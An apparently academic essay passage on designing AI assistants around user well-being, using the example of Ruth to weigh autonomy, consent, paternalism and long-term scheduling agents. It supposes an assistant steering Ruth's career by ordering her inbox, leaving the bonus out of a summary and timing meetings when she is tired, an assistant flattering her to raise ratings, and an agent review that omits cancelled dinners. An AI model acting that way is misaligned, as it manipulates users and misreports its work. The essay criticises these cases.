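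A system could treat a person's judgement of her life as evidence of her well-being or as what constitutes it. The choice affects what the system should do when that judgement conflicts with other signs of how she is doing. Suppose Ruth rates her life at 3, but her health, friendships and daily moods would lead an observer to expect a 7. A system that treats both figures as equally reliable evidence would estimate 5. A system that takes her judgement to constitute her well-being would stay at 3, unless it had reason to think she was misinformed or had been manipulated.

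Treating the judgement as evidence offers some protection against gaming. If an assistant raises Ruth's rating by flattering her, a designer can say that the measure has become less reliable and that her life has not improved. But a system may trust its other evidence too much. If its estimate is 5, it might decide that Ruth needs less help than she says she does, even though her judgement could have identified a problem that the other data missed, such as work she no longer respects.

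### Guidance and control

Even if an assistant correctly estimated what is best for Ruth, that would not entitle it to use every available means to bring it about. Suppose she would have the better life as a midwife. The assistant could put the university's letter at the top of her inbox, leave the annual bonus out of its summary of the partnership, and schedule a meeting with the firm for when she will be tired. This might help her reach the better life, but it would also take the decision away from her.

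People who value autonomy object to such interference even when it succeeds, because they think a person has a right to direct her own life. *Positive Alignment* tries to respect this right by distinguishing guidance the user has consented to from goals a designer imposes. Ruth could ask the assistant to withhold the list of billed hours until nine each morning. The assistant would then be helping her pursue her own aim, even if she was annoyed with it while she waited.

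Consent becomes harder to interpret when Ruth changes her mind. At seven she may ask for the list after all, and the assistant has to decide which request to follow. *Position* would let users override the assistant or switch modes at any time. This protects Ruth from being trapped by an earlier decision, but it also makes it easier for her to break a commitment she wanted help keeping. She could choose in advance to have overrides take effect after a short delay, such as ten minutes.

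*Position* also recommends that assistants give brief reasons when they disagree with a user, referring to the user's stated goals or to evidence. The user can then reject those reasons. *Tailored to you* mentions an experiment in which people seldom adopted an AI system's moral advice when it was badly justified, so at least some users consider the reasons. However, *Position* accepts that its safeguards cannot remove all paternalism. If most users never change the settings, the designer's default will shape their conversations, and labels such as "coach" can also steer users.

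Following every instruction would not make the assistant neutral. Ruth may want someone to question her, and an assistant that never does gives her less help than she asked for. Measuring her well-being poses a different risk to her freedom. Useful follow-up questions might cover her marriage, her health or her regrets, and a company that stored the answers would know a great deal about how to influence her. *Position* therefore recommends that such data collection be voluntary and minimal.

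### Assistants with a bounded task

Many tasks raise none of these problems. *Position* treats immediate preferences as a reasonable target for summarising, coding and finding information. When Ruth asks for a summary of a tax case, she needs it to be accurate, clear and short enough to read before her meeting. She can check some of this within minutes, and a colleague can catch mistakes she misses. Knowing her opinion of her life would not help the assistant write a better summary.

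An assistant limited to such tasks also needs less personal information, and its mistakes are usually easier to contain. Ruth decides what to do with the summary, so she can take her wider aims into account herself. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' idea of a purpose-built tool fits this case well, because nobody expects the tool to suit every part of her life.

The argument is weaker for an agent that acts on Ruth's behalf for years. Suppose she lets it manage her diary and tells it to schedule client meetings as early as possible. Once a week, the earliest available time is the evening she usually has dinner with her sister, so the agent cancels the dinner. Over five years, it cancels 260 dinners. Every cancellation follows her instruction, and she might approve each one if asked. But she has never considered whether she wants a life with 260 fewer dinners with her sister.

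A fixed rule could protect those dinners if Ruth thought of it in time, but she could not list every such conflict in advance, particularly if the agent also handled her messages and savings. Because the agent acts without consulting her, she also has fewer chances to notice that many small decisions are changing her life.

The agent could instead review the pattern with her every few months. It might show her how many dinners with her sister it had cancelled and what she had gained, then ask whether she wanted to continue. Her answer would be a global preference about part of her life, and the agent could use it to limit future bookings without giving her whole life a score. If its training did not reward her approval in these reviews, it would have no incentive to persuade her to care less about her sister. But she could judge only what the review included. If it listed 260 successful client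 meetings and left out the dinners, she might well tell the agent to carry on.
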